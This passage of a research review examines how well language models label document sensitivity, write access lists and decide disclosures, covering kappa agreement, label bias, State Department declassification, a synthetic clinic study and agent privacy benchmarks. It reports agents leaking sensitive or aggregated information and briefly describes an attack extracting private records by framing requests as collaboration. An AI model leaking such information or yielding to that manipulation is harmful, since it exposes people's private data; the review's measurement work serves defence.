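Two reviewers also labeled 200 of the test items without seeing the official answers. The model disagreed with the official answer on 25 of these items, and the reviewers decided that the official answer was wrong in 15 of those cases. At least 7.5% of the official answers in that sample were therefore wrong, so a difference of two or three percentage points between models means little.

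This research often uses invented files. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), for example, models sort synthetic clinic documents into sensitivity tiers. Real archives are harder to judge because they contain half-finished drafts, old abbreviations and email threads on several subjects.

### How closely do people and models agree?

When nobody knows the correct label, researchers often measure how closely a model agrees with a person. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading if one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a person and a model each mark 90 of 100 files General and 10 Confidential. If both chose the files at random, they would still agree on about 82, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

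Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the person and the model agree on 94 of the 100 files, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, compared how OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators labeled five properties of 80 tools that an agent might use, such as one that unlocks a door or pays a bill. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95 across all five properties but only 0.77 for sensitivity, the lowest of the five. The model and the annotators agreed perfectly on whether a tool acts on the local computer, an outside service or a physical device.

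This difference makes sense because a tool's description usually makes clear what the tool acts on, but the tool's sensitivity depends on how much harm someone could do with it. The annotators rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could lead a user to a fraudulent site, while the model rated it low. Rating a tool's sensitivity too low could let an agent use the tool when the security policy should have prevented it.

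Ji and colleagues treated the human label as correct when the model's label differed, so their test could not reveal human mistakes. Tools are also easier to judge than most documents, because a tool comes with a short description of what it does, while a 40-page contract may have only one sensitive clause.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* found weaker agreement on invented office tasks. If the model and the person had used the three sensitivity ratings equally often, the 60% agreement described earlier would mean a kappa of 0.4. General carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement on sensitivity, because kappa on the same records was 0.92 for which permissions each task required.

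The same reviewer produced the human ratings and settled the disputes, which weakens the finding that the human was usually right. The reviewer did admit some mistakes, accepting the model's answer in ten of the 20 records where the two disagreed about permissions. A stronger test would have several people rate real files and someone else settle the disputes.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people and 13 language models to rate how private 250 texts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The texts included blog posts, Reddit confessions and Enron emails. People generally agreed little with one another. The models agreed with the average human rating much more than people agreed with one another, but they agreed less with any one person.

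A model may therefore be a good guide to what people on average consider private, which is useful for a company that has no policy of its own. But a company's rules can differ sharply from public opinion. For example, most people would see nothing private in a list of pump parts, but the list may reveal an unannounced product.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

How much wrong labels harm a model that learns from them depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

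Suppose a company has 1,000 harmless delivery memos, and hurried employees mislabel a random 200 of them Confidential. A model trained on these memos finds nothing that distinguishes the 200 from the rest, so it learns to label every delivery memo Public. It classifies all 1,000 correctly, but its answers match only 80% of the employees' labels.

Now suppose that 800 of the memos are marked Confidential because their authors used a template with that default. The model learns to call every delivery memo Confidential. It again matches 80% of the labels, but it is wrong about all 1,000 memos. Someone who knew only the 80% score could not tell this model from the good one.

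The same point can be put more generally. Take a group of documents that look alike to the model, and let *s* be the share that are truly sensitive. As before, *q* is the chance that a harmless document carries a Secret label and *u* the chance that a sensitive one is marked Public. The share of the group labeled Secret is

*s*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *s*)*q*.

With enough examples, the model learns this share accurately. If it weighs both kinds of prediction error equally, it predicts Secret when the share is above one half. When *q* and *u* are both 20%, the share is above one half exactly when *s* is, so the labelling errors don't change the prediction. When *q* is 40% and *u* is zero, the share passes one half when *s* exceeds 1/6. The model then marks a whole group Secret even if just under five-sixths of its documents are harmless. Training on more documents with the same bias would not correct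 this threshold.

If the company knew *q* and *u*, it could infer *s* from the labels. It can estimate *q* and *u* by reviewing random samples, but it would need a separate sample for each type of document, because delivery memos may be over-labeled 80% of the time and contracts hardly ever.

Testing the model on new documents does not reveal this bias if the same people labeled them. Zainab and colleagues treat the officials' original markings as reliable answers because trained officials applied them under formal rules. But US audits found that such officials overclassify some documents. BERT's 89.1% accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts the marking an official chose, which is not always the correct one. Souza and colleagues similarly argue that the consistency of an algorithm's data limits how accurate it can be.

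Bias can also enter during the review. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes a classifier that learns from a human reviewer's decisions after each batch of documents. If the reviewer withholds every mention of a foreign ambassador in the first batch, the classifier will tend to flag ambassadors in the next one. The reviewer may then take those flags as evidence that the earlier decisions were right, even though the flags are based on those decisions.

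### Can a biased model still find wrong labels?

A model trained on imperfect labels can point out documents whose labels don't fit the usual pattern. Souza and colleagues looked at unclassified cables that their algorithm had rated most likely to be classified, and found hundreds whose recorded label was wrong. The text of one, about Japanese sensitivity over US inspection of nuclear facilities, showed that it had originally been Confidential. Other cables had arrived as Secret before someone re-sent them as unclassified. Experts with security clearances thought that many more would have been highly sensitive at the time, including an informant's account of the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

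Souza and colleagues also report examples of overclassification, but this method can find only labels that differ from those on similar documents. The model will flag one embassy's lunch menus as overclassified if that embassy marks them Confidential and the others don't, but if every embassy does so, the model will predict Confidential for all of them.

This limit also applies to a project at Columbia University's History Lab, which collects declassified records. History Lab (2025) reports that models trained on past decisions predict classification with 93% accuracy, and proposes using them to find documents kept secret unnecessarily. But the more accurately a model reproduces past decisions, the fewer of them it will disagree with. The documents where its prediction differs from the past decision are a good place for a human reviewer to start, but their number doesn't measure how much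 overclassification there is.

### The State Department's declassification model

The largest practical test comes from the State Department, which uses a model to help decide which 25-year-old cables still need protection. The department trained it on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model therefore learns to copy those reviewers' decisions, including any excess caution, rather than the original Confidential and Secret marks.

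The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. It recommends releasing cables with low scores and keeping those with high scores secret, and people decide the rest. In a trial on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, it agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time, according to Government Executive (2023). Jeffery Charlston, who runs the department's review program, separately reported in an article for the American Historical Association that the model was correct in 99.29% of its decisions to release and 81.43% of its decisions to withhold. The department designed it to be overprotective, and people check every decision to withhold.

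In 2023 the department used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. At first, the model's decisions were uncertain for 39% of them. After reviewers checked a sample of the decisions and the department retrained the model, the uncertain share fell to 8%. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports how often reviewers agreed with the model before and after retraining.

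| Model's decision | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Release, before retraining | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| Withhold, before retraining | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Release, after retraining | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Withhold, after retraining | 405 | 58.1% |

The figures for release are less impressive than they look. The department eventually declassified 98% of the cables, so a program that released all of them would have been wrong only 2% of the time. The model still did better, with errors in at most 0.5% of the releases that reviewers checked. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

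The 58.1% agreement rate means that reviewers rejected about 170 of the 405 decisions to withhold, when the team had expected them to reject about 60. The team attributed the gap to reviewers misreading the declassification guidance and says that going over the policy with them resolved it. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with the model's exposed the mistake. But if the reviewers of 2020 and 2021 had misread the guidance in the same way, the model would have learned the same mistake, and the high agreement would have given the team no reason to look for it.

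Neither the historians nor the State Department measured how much overclassification a model reproduces from its training data. In 2016, Souza and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on how much officials agree about what should be secret, and they called for double-blind tests.

Researchers could test whether a model has learned to overclassify from the marks it was trained on. A panel with security clearances would review several hundred randomly chosen documents without seeing their original marks. Researchers would then train a model on the original marks of other documents and compare its predictions for the panel's documents with both the original marks and the panel's decisions. If the model matched 93% of the original marks but only 75% of the panel's decisions, and was too strict in most of its disagreements with the panel, it would have learned to overclassify. Some panel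 members should come from outside the agency, because reviewers who face the same penalties for a leak are likely to share the bias the test is meant to find.

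## Can a model decide who may receive a document?

Whether a billing clerk may read a medical record depends on her job, her reason for asking and the clinic's rules, as well as on what the record contains.

In 2004 the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum proposed an account of privacy, called contextual integrity, that covers these other facts. On this account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. Five parameters describe a flow: the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves, such as in confidence or with the subject's consent).

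For example, a nurse who sends a patient's HIV result in confidence to the treating doctor follows the norms of medicine. Sending the same result to the patient's landlord breaks those norms, although only the recipient has changed. If the recipient is a researcher, whether the flow follows the norms may depend on the transmission principle, such as whether the patient consented to the study.

Contextual integrity is a way to check an information flow against norms, but it doesn't supply the norms. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, restricts who may see a clinical record, but it doesn't necessarily settle which nurse at a clinic may open which patient's chart. Someone at the clinic has to decide that, and an access list records the decision.

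### A clinic with model-written labels

*Privacy Conductor*, by Ryan Thornton and colleagues, tested whether models can write access lists as well as descriptive labels. The researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents, such as lab reports, billing statements and performance reviews, and 24 people who might ask for them. Each person requested every document, for a total of 2,520 requests.

A fixed program, called the gate, decided each request. Every document had a sensitivity tier, such as "financial", and an access list of roles, such as Doctor and Nurse. The gate released a document only if the requester's role was on the list. For a document about an individual, the requester also had to be assigned to that person, so a doctor couldn't open the chart of another doctor's patient. The gate read neither the document nor the wording of the request. When a person wrote the labels, the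 gate released 259 documents and refused 2,261 requests, exactly as the clinic's policy required.

The researchers then had models write the labels and changed nothing else. They tested six models, one of them with and without extended reasoning, and each of the seven configurations labeled all the documents five times. The models saw each document's title, type, subject and full text, and definitions of the tiers and roles. In the table, the last column compares all five runs, and the other figures come from the first run.

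| Model | Tier right | Access list right | Wrongful releases | Wrongful refusals | Decisions that changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
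| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models assigned tiers more accurately than access lists. When the researchers restored the human label one field at a time, they traced every violation to errors in the access list.

The gate granted between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests it should have refused, and refused between 10% and 39% of those it should have granted. Real staff mostly ask for documents they are entitled to see, so wrongful refusals would probably be the more common error in daily use.

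Requiring an assignment also kept many labeling mistakes from doing harm. GPT-5.4 added more roles to the access lists than it left out, yet it caused only nine wrongful releases. For most documents, an extra role gives someone access only if that person is also assigned to the subject. A company with equally bad lists but no such check would wrongly release more documents.

Labeling the same documents again changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions. With Opus 4.8, wrongful releases ranged from 34 to 57 across runs. A clinic that labeled its files once would keep whichever policy that run produced. This variation would remain even if some of the human labels were wrong, because it comes from comparing each model only with itself. The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is harder to interpret, because the researchers could turn down random sampling for OpenAI's models but ran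 Anthropic's at default settings.

Larger models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.4 did worse on access lists than either of its smaller versions. Majority votes didn't reliably help either. A vote over five Sonnet 5 runs produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any of the runs alone. Voting can't correct an error that a model repeats in every run. GPT-5.4 gave the same access list all five times for 76% of the documents, but its first list was right for only 23%, so it repeated the same wrong list for at least half of the documents.

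In a second test, without the gate, the models judged 214 disclosures of health information from real court cases. GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, matching the courts' view in 87.8% of cases, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. A model that never prohibited a disclosure but judged the other 194 cases correctly would have scored 90.7%. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the true share of prohibited disclosures that GPT-5.4-mini would permit could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

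### Does the text determine the access list?

Thornton and colleagues argue that the models failed because an access list doesn't follow from a document's content. If so, more capable models wouldn't solve the problem.

A document's text alone does not determine who may receive it. Suppose two clinics hold identical discharge summaries. One lets billing staff read them to check insurance claims, and the other gives billing staff only the treatment codes. A model that sees only the summary cannot tell the clinics apart, so any access list it writes will be wrong for at least one of them. If 60% of clinics let billing staff read the summaries, no model could be right more than 60% of the time from the text alone.

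*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's action can look reasonable given everything the agent sees and still break a rule. The deciding fact may be in a document's metadata, the organization's structure or something that happened earlier in the session. A contractor's request for a design file, for example, may look normal to an agent that doesn't know his project ended last week.

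But the clinic experiment doesn't show how much of the models' error came from missing information. All seven configurations received the same text and instructions, yet they got between 23% and 80% of the access lists right, so missing information can't be the only cause. GPT-5.4-mini may have interpreted the instructions more accurately than GPT-5.4, or its default choices may happen to resemble those of the person who wrote the labels.

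The instructions also left gaps. They gave rules for four broad kinds of record: clinical, financial, employment and specially protected (such as mental health notes). But the human labels used nine different access lists. The instructions allowed patients to receive public materials but didn't specify whether a patient may read her own lab report. They also required models to list every role that legitimately applied and to grant the minimum necessary, which a careful reader could find hard to reconcile.

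Only one person wrote the reference labels, and the study didn't compare them with anyone else's, so an apparent mistake by a model might be a point on which two clinic managers would also disagree. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement on a related task, in which 599 people judged whether an agent's message leaked sensitive information. Annotators agreed 78.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. If clinic staff agreed no better than that on access lists, a model that matched one of them 80% of the time would agree with that person about as often as a colleague would.

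The clinic's documents were also synthetic and all medical. A model wrote their text from the finished labels, which may have made the tiers easier to recognize. The right recipients might be easier or harder to guess in a law firm or a factory.

### Would the full policy close the gap?

A clinic could write down much of the missing policy in a short table. In the experiment, 19 of the 21 document types always had the same tier. A table that gave each type its most common tier would have been right for 100 of the 105 documents (95%), while the best model was right for 86%. The clinic could make a similar table for access lists and use a model only for exceptions, such as a clinical note that mentions substance abuse. Every model assigned the right tier to all or nearly all of these specially protected documents.

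Thornton and colleagues didn't run the experiment with the full policy, so we don't know how much the models would improve. If GPT-5.4's access lists went from 23% correct to nearly 100%, the original failure was mostly due to missing information. If they stayed far below that, the model also has trouble applying rules. It would also be useful to compare the models with two people working from the original instructions.

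Other studies give mixed evidence on how well models apply rules they are given. *LLMAC* (2026) reports that a language-model system made the right access decision 98.5% of the time on its own test set and could trace each decision to a condition in the policy. A conventional rule-based system scored 58.5% on the same test. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because a conventional program that contains all the rules should score close to 100%, as the clinic's gate did. The conventional system probably lacked some of the rules that determined the right answers. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), however, cites a benchmark of invented organizations on which GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, and newer models may do better.

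A policy in everyday language can also mislead a model. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions by smartphone users about whether an app could use data such as their location or contacts. Without any information about the user, models matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of the tasks. The researchers then gave the models each user's short description of their privacy preferences. Agreement rose for some users, to 100% in the best cases, and fell for others. The quality of the description seemed to matter, as did whether it fit the user's actual choices. When users reviewed their disagreements with the model, they preferred its decision 49% of the time.

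A company's written policy can have the same faults as these statements. It may allow staff to share customer data only when necessary, while the sales team sends it to distributors every week. A model that follows the written policy will stop the sales team from sending the data, while one that learns from past emails will allow it.

Even a complete and accurate policy doesn't list who works on which project today. In the clinic, the gate looked up assignments in a separate list, so the models didn't need that information. An agent that makes the whole decision itself would also need that list, and the list would have to be current.

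### How often do agents share too much?

In the clinic, the gate kept a document from the assistant unless the requester was allowed to read it. Many other agents can read everything their user can, and they decide what to include in a message. Researchers have tested such decisions for several years. In ConfAIde, an early benchmark, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). PrivacyLens, from 2024, extended the tests from answers to actions and found substantial leaks even when the prompt included an instruction to protect privacy.

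*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with company documents in 125 office scenarios. In each scenario, an agent had to send a message using four pieces of information the recipient needed and leaving out four the recipient should not see. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 disclosed at least one forbidden item in 16% to 51% of cases.

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed. An agent can leak less by sharing less, so a leak rate is meaningful only alongside a measure of usefulness. GPT-5 passed on 93% of the needed information and leaked in 28% of cases. It leaked more often in messages to a superior (36%) than in messages to people outside the company (17%), which suggests that it takes some account of who the recipient is. More reasoning made little difference. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger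 ones were more useful but leaked more. GPT-5 leaked nearly twice as often when a user listed sources for it to consult without removing the sensitive ones.

Telling GPT-5 to consider the sender, the recipient and each item before acting cut its leaks from 28% to 22% of cases. The share of needed information it passed on also fell, from 93% to 85%. The instructions covered how to think about privacy in general but didn't include a company's own rules.

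Newer agents still leak sensitive information in tests designed to elicit leaks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks in applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asked for a progress report for a hiring manager, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive record from the candidate's background check. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest leak rate, 32.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 94.4%. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks.

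These rates don't show how often agents leak in ordinary work. The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also worded many requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. And the agents never saw the privacy rules the researchers used to judge them.

Comparisons within the test are more informative. On average, the agents leaked 17% of the credit card details that they should have protected, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. They were much more likely to leak information that is sensitive only for a particular recipient than information that looks sensitive everywhere. This fits the clinic result, where models were better at recognizing sensitive content than at choosing who should read it.

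The surrounding software also affected the leak rate. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in one agent program and 43.6% in another. When the first program ran each task five times, 46% of tasks had at least one leak. A company that tests an agent only once on each task will therefore underestimate the risk of using it every day.

*Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of 15 agents that operate a computer's applications, also found that how well an agent does its tasks is a poor guide to how often it leaks information. Leak rates differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that performed about equally well.

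All these tests involve cooperative users, but a requester who wants the information can shape the conversation in which the model decides. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) obtained private records by presenting their requests as ordinary collaboration on a shared document.

### Can training improve the judgment?

One training method, CI-RL, rewards a model for including text strings that a task requires and penalizes it for including forbidden ones. Tamber and colleagues compared it with a method that uses people's opinions. In the second method, the model writes four answers to each request during training. A judge model reads what human annotators wrote about two earlier answers to the same request, compares the new answers in pairs, and scores them. The table gives results on 200 test scenarios for Nemotron, a small open model, and for GPT-5.5,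 which received neither kind of training in the study.

| Model | Leaks something sensitive | Omits something needed | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before this training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron with CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron with human opinions | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

CI-RL reduced leaks partly by making the model leave out more of what recipients needed. Training on human opinions reduced leaks further without increasing these omissions. Nemotron still performed far worse than GPT-5.5 after this training, so the study doesn't show whether the best models would gain as much.

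Training has also helped agents that store facts about their user decide which ones to mention in each new task. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the CIMemories benchmark to measure the share of private facts that a small model disclosed inappropriately at least once over 48 tasks. The share was about 26% without special training, 21% with CI-RL and under 5% with the paper's own method. The benchmark has weaknesses. Models wrote its answer key, and its creators released a large part of the data without labels, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

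Later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking training for helpfulness can make a model worse at distinguishing necessary disclosures from inappropriate ones. For instance, the model may start mentioning a family's inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a model to its own work would need to repeat the privacy tests afterward.

These methods teach widely shared norms. Annotators recruited online know that a landlord shouldn't be told about a tenant's therapy, but not whether a pump manufacturer's distributors may see next quarter's prices, so training a model on their opinions won't teach it that rule.

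### Do models notice when harmless items reveal a secret?

Models are good at combining scattered facts, and tests suggest that they often state the result without checking whether they should. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built 1,000 tasks in which no single record reveals a secret but two to five records together do. In the paper's opening example, an agent prepares an expense report using a restaurant charge, a calendar entry, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses, then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

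Six models, including GPT-5.4, completed 98% of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 79% when the secret required two records to 93% when it required five. With reasoning on, four of the models disclosed the secret in 81% of cases instead of 89%. Adding an instruction to report only what the task required lowered this to 70%. Training one of the models on examples of safe answers cut its disclosure rate from 78% to 65% on a separate set of tasks.

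The researchers put a clue in every record the agent needed, so real tasks would rarely be this dangerous. Still, the test shows that the model fails even though it can see the connection. In 11% of the cases with reasoning switched on, the secret appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. In some of these, the model may have noticed the problem and withheld the secret, but the researchers didn't establish why it was left out.

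An agent with memory can combine clues it receives over weeks. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 histories in which separate conversations together reveal a secret, for example that a user is repaying overdue rent at a particular center on a particular date. They then gave an agent an ordinary request that didn't require the secret. A small model disclosed the full secret in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, and in 23% when it could read the whole history. These rates are lower than those of Qiao and colleagues, partly because a case counted only if the answer linked the service, the place and the date to the right person in at least two of three attempts.

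Hiding the links between records reduced disclosures even when the sensitive details stayed visible. Where records shared a name or identifier, the researchers replaced it with a different label in each passage. For one memory system, disclosures fell from 15% to 2% of cases. Masking the details themselves stopped the disclosures but also made the agent fail at more of its tasks. A second model that filtered the agent's answers nearly eliminated disclosures without causing more failures. The researchers had told this model what each task permitted.

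The problem also arises when no single agent has all the information. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), an attacker questions several agents, each of which shares something that looks harmless, such as a table matching customer numbers to names or to products. The attacker joins the tables and learns who bought what. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that a limit on what each agent reveals doesn't guarantee an equally strict limit for a chain of agents. Even a single agent's web searches can reveal information in combination. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studied what an observer could infer from a research agent's queries alone. Privacy instructions had inconsistent effects, but training the agent with a penalty for successful inferences reduced the leaks.

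None of these experiments asked a model to judge in advance whether a collection should be secret. However, when building their tasks, Qiao and colleagues used models to check that each set of records revealed the intended secret and that no single record did. When people reviewed 30% of the tasks, they agreed with these checks 94% of the time. The models knew which secret to look for, and the researchers had repaired or discarded tasks that failed, so the figure doesn't measure how well a model would find an unknown secret. In the earlier example of a company that plans to buy a supplier, a model that knew of the plan could probably check whether the trips, the invoice and the room booking reveal it. Without that knowledge, it would have to infer both that the records point to a purchase and that the company wants to keep it secret.

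## Should a model be allowed to set or change a label?

When a person and a model have each labeled a file, the organization needs a rule for which label its software should apply. The software could always use the person's label, always use the model's, use the higher of the two, use the lower, or send the file to a reviewer whenever the labels differ. The rule determines how much power the model has. If the software uses the higher label, the model can restrict a file but never open it to more people, and using the lower label has the opposite effect.

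### Five arrangements compared

Suppose a company has 1,000 documents, 100 of them sensitive, and labels each one Confidential or Public. Employees mark 30% of the 900 harmless documents Confidential and 10% of the sensitive ones Public. A model marks 10% of the harmless documents Confidential and 15% of the sensitive ones Public. With these invented rates, the model is much better than employees at labeling harmless documents and slightly worse at labeling sensitive ones.

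If the errors are independent, the employee and the model both mark a harmless document Confidential 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1), and at least one of them does 37% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). Both miss a sensitive document 1.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.15), and at least one misses it 23.5% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.85). The last column of the table shows how often an agent that has read ten harmless documents could not email an outsider.

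| Arrangement | Harmless documents marked Confidential | Sensitive documents marked Public | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label only | 270 | 10 | 97% |
| Model label only | 90 | 15 | 65% |
| Higher of the two | 333 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Lower of the two | 27 | 23.5 | 26% |
| Perfect review of disagreements | 27 | 1.5 | 26% |

The employee and the model disagree on 328 of the 1,000 documents, 306 harmless and 22 sensitive. If a reviewer who is always right decides these cases, the only errors left are those that the employee and the model both made. At ten minutes a document, the review takes about 55 hours, compared with 167 for all 1,000.

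Without a reviewer, the rule that causes the least total harm depends on the ratio of the harm from a missed sensitive document to the harm from a needless label. Using the lower of the human and model labels is best when the ratio is below about seven, using the model's label alone is best between about seven and 18, and using the higher of the two is best above 18. With these numbers, using the human label alone is never best, because the model's label alone causes less harm at ratios below 36 and the higher of the two causes less harm at ratios above about seven.

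Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer has the same error rates as the employees, and her errors are independent of theirs, the company ends up with about 119 needless labels and 3.7 missed documents. If she marks every disputed file Confidential, the company gets the same 333 needless labels as under the higher-of-two rule and also pays for 55 hours of her time. She is likely to do this if she would be blamed for a leak but not for a needless label.

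A company can also review only the cases, about 72 of them, where the employee chose Public and the model chose Confidential. If it keeps the employee's label on everything else, missed documents fall from ten to 1.5 and needless labels stay at 270. Reviewing the opposite disagreements takes more work, because there are about 257 files that the employee marked Confidential and the model would lower. The model is right in about 95% of those cases, but a reviewer who gets used to agreeing and approves every change will release 13.5 sensitive documents. With the 1.5 that neither the employee nor the model flagged, that makes 15, as many as the model would have missed alone.

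### When people and models make the same mistakes

The model's errors are unlikely to be independent of the employees' errors if it learned from their labels. In an extreme case, the employees over-label every harmless document that the model over-labels, and the model misses every sensitive document that they miss. The error rates are the same as before, but combining the labels no longer helps. Using the higher label gives 270 needless labels and ten misses, the same as the employees alone, and using the lower gives 90 and 15, the same as the model alone.

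The number of disagreements falls from 328 to 185, but a perfect review of those 185 leaves 90 needless labels instead of 27, and ten missed documents instead of 1.5. A manager could easily mistake the drop in disagreements for progress.

Partial overlap also does damage. If the employee is wrong with probability *a*, the model with probability *b*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

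*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perfect review leaves 64 needless labels and about five missed documents, three times as many misses as when the errors are independent.

Training a model on other data removes only some of the overlap between its mistakes and an employee's. A template with "Confidential" in its footer can mislead both. Both can also lack the same fact. For example, a travel booking may be secret only because of the traveler's mission, which neither the employee nor the model may know.

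The company can't find errors that the employee and the model share by checking only the documents on which they disagree, so it would have to check some on which they agree. If their errors are independent, 26% of the documents that both call Confidential are harmless. In the extreme case of shared errors, 51% are. A random sample of 100 of these documents would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

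### When nobody chose the label

The case for letting a model set labels is strongest where the existing label does not reflect anyone's judgment. The table adds a model to the earlier example of a company whose default label is either General (low) or Confidential (high). The model has the same error rates as before, and errors are again assumed to be independent. Each cell gives needless labels, then missed sensitive files.

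| Arrangement | Low default | High default |
|---|---|---|
| Human label only | 0 and 60 | 600 and 0 |
| Model label only | 90 and 15 | 90 and 15 |
| Higher of the two | 90 and 9 | 630 and 0 |
| Lower of the two | 0 and 66 | 60 and 15 |

Allowing a model only to raise labels repairs most of the harm from the low default but makes the high default slightly worse, because the 600 needless labels can be removed only by a model that may also lower them. The company could therefore give the model more power over labels that came from a template than over labels an author picked, but its software would first have to record how each label was set.

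### The Pentagon's pilot

The US Defense Department is preparing to automate part of its classification work. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), his memo calls for a small deployment within six months, by early April 2027, and puts the Air Force's top civilian official in charge.

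Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems, slow innovation and delay the release of information to the public. An August notice to industry had described similar problems, with hundreds of officials with original classification authority recording their decisions in old programs, high error rates and frequent overclassification. The notice also mentions a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. An employee who read a page a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 1,300 years to finish, so without a model, nobody is realistically going to read most of those pages soon.

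If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That could mean that officials make the decisions and ACME stores them, so that every analyst who looks up a radar's range finds the same answer. It could also mean that ACME proposes the decisions. Under Obama's order only authorized officials may make these decisions, so one of them would still have to adopt each proposal. An official who adopts several hundred a day would have little time to examine any of them.

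The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use, or whether it had concerns about using them on sensitive information. To judge the results, outsiders would also need to know the system's error rates for harmless and sensitive documents separately, and who can overrule it.

Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, thinks automation could reduce both excessive and insufficient protection. He also expects it to help information reach the allies and units that need it. He thinks most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to be a serious worry. But he warns that a model could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that an ally with weak security could lose what it receives. An adversary could also piece together a secret from many separate releases, a risk he raises as the aggregation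 problem.

The size of the backlog supports his concern about speed. If a model reviewed all of it and wrongly released one page in 1,000, it would release 140,000 pages by mistake.

Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed. Ruling out rare errors takes a large test. If reviewers check *n* of a model's decisions to release and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one release in 10,000 is wrong, they would have to check about 30,000 releases without finding an error, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each.

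Little public news of the pilot has appeared since. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (2026) records that members discussed an earlier ACME briefing by the Air Force and a research organization called ARLIS, but not what the members concluded. Federal News Network published *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) on November 24. The headline may refer to the pilot Feinberg had ordered, so it isn't good evidence that the department has moved beyond a trial.

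The Air Force had tried to automate marking before. In January 2023 it hired Polysentry to build software that tags documents with classification markings based on adjustable government policies, according to The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023). It isn't clear whether any of that work went into ACME.

### Microsoft's plan for unlabeled files

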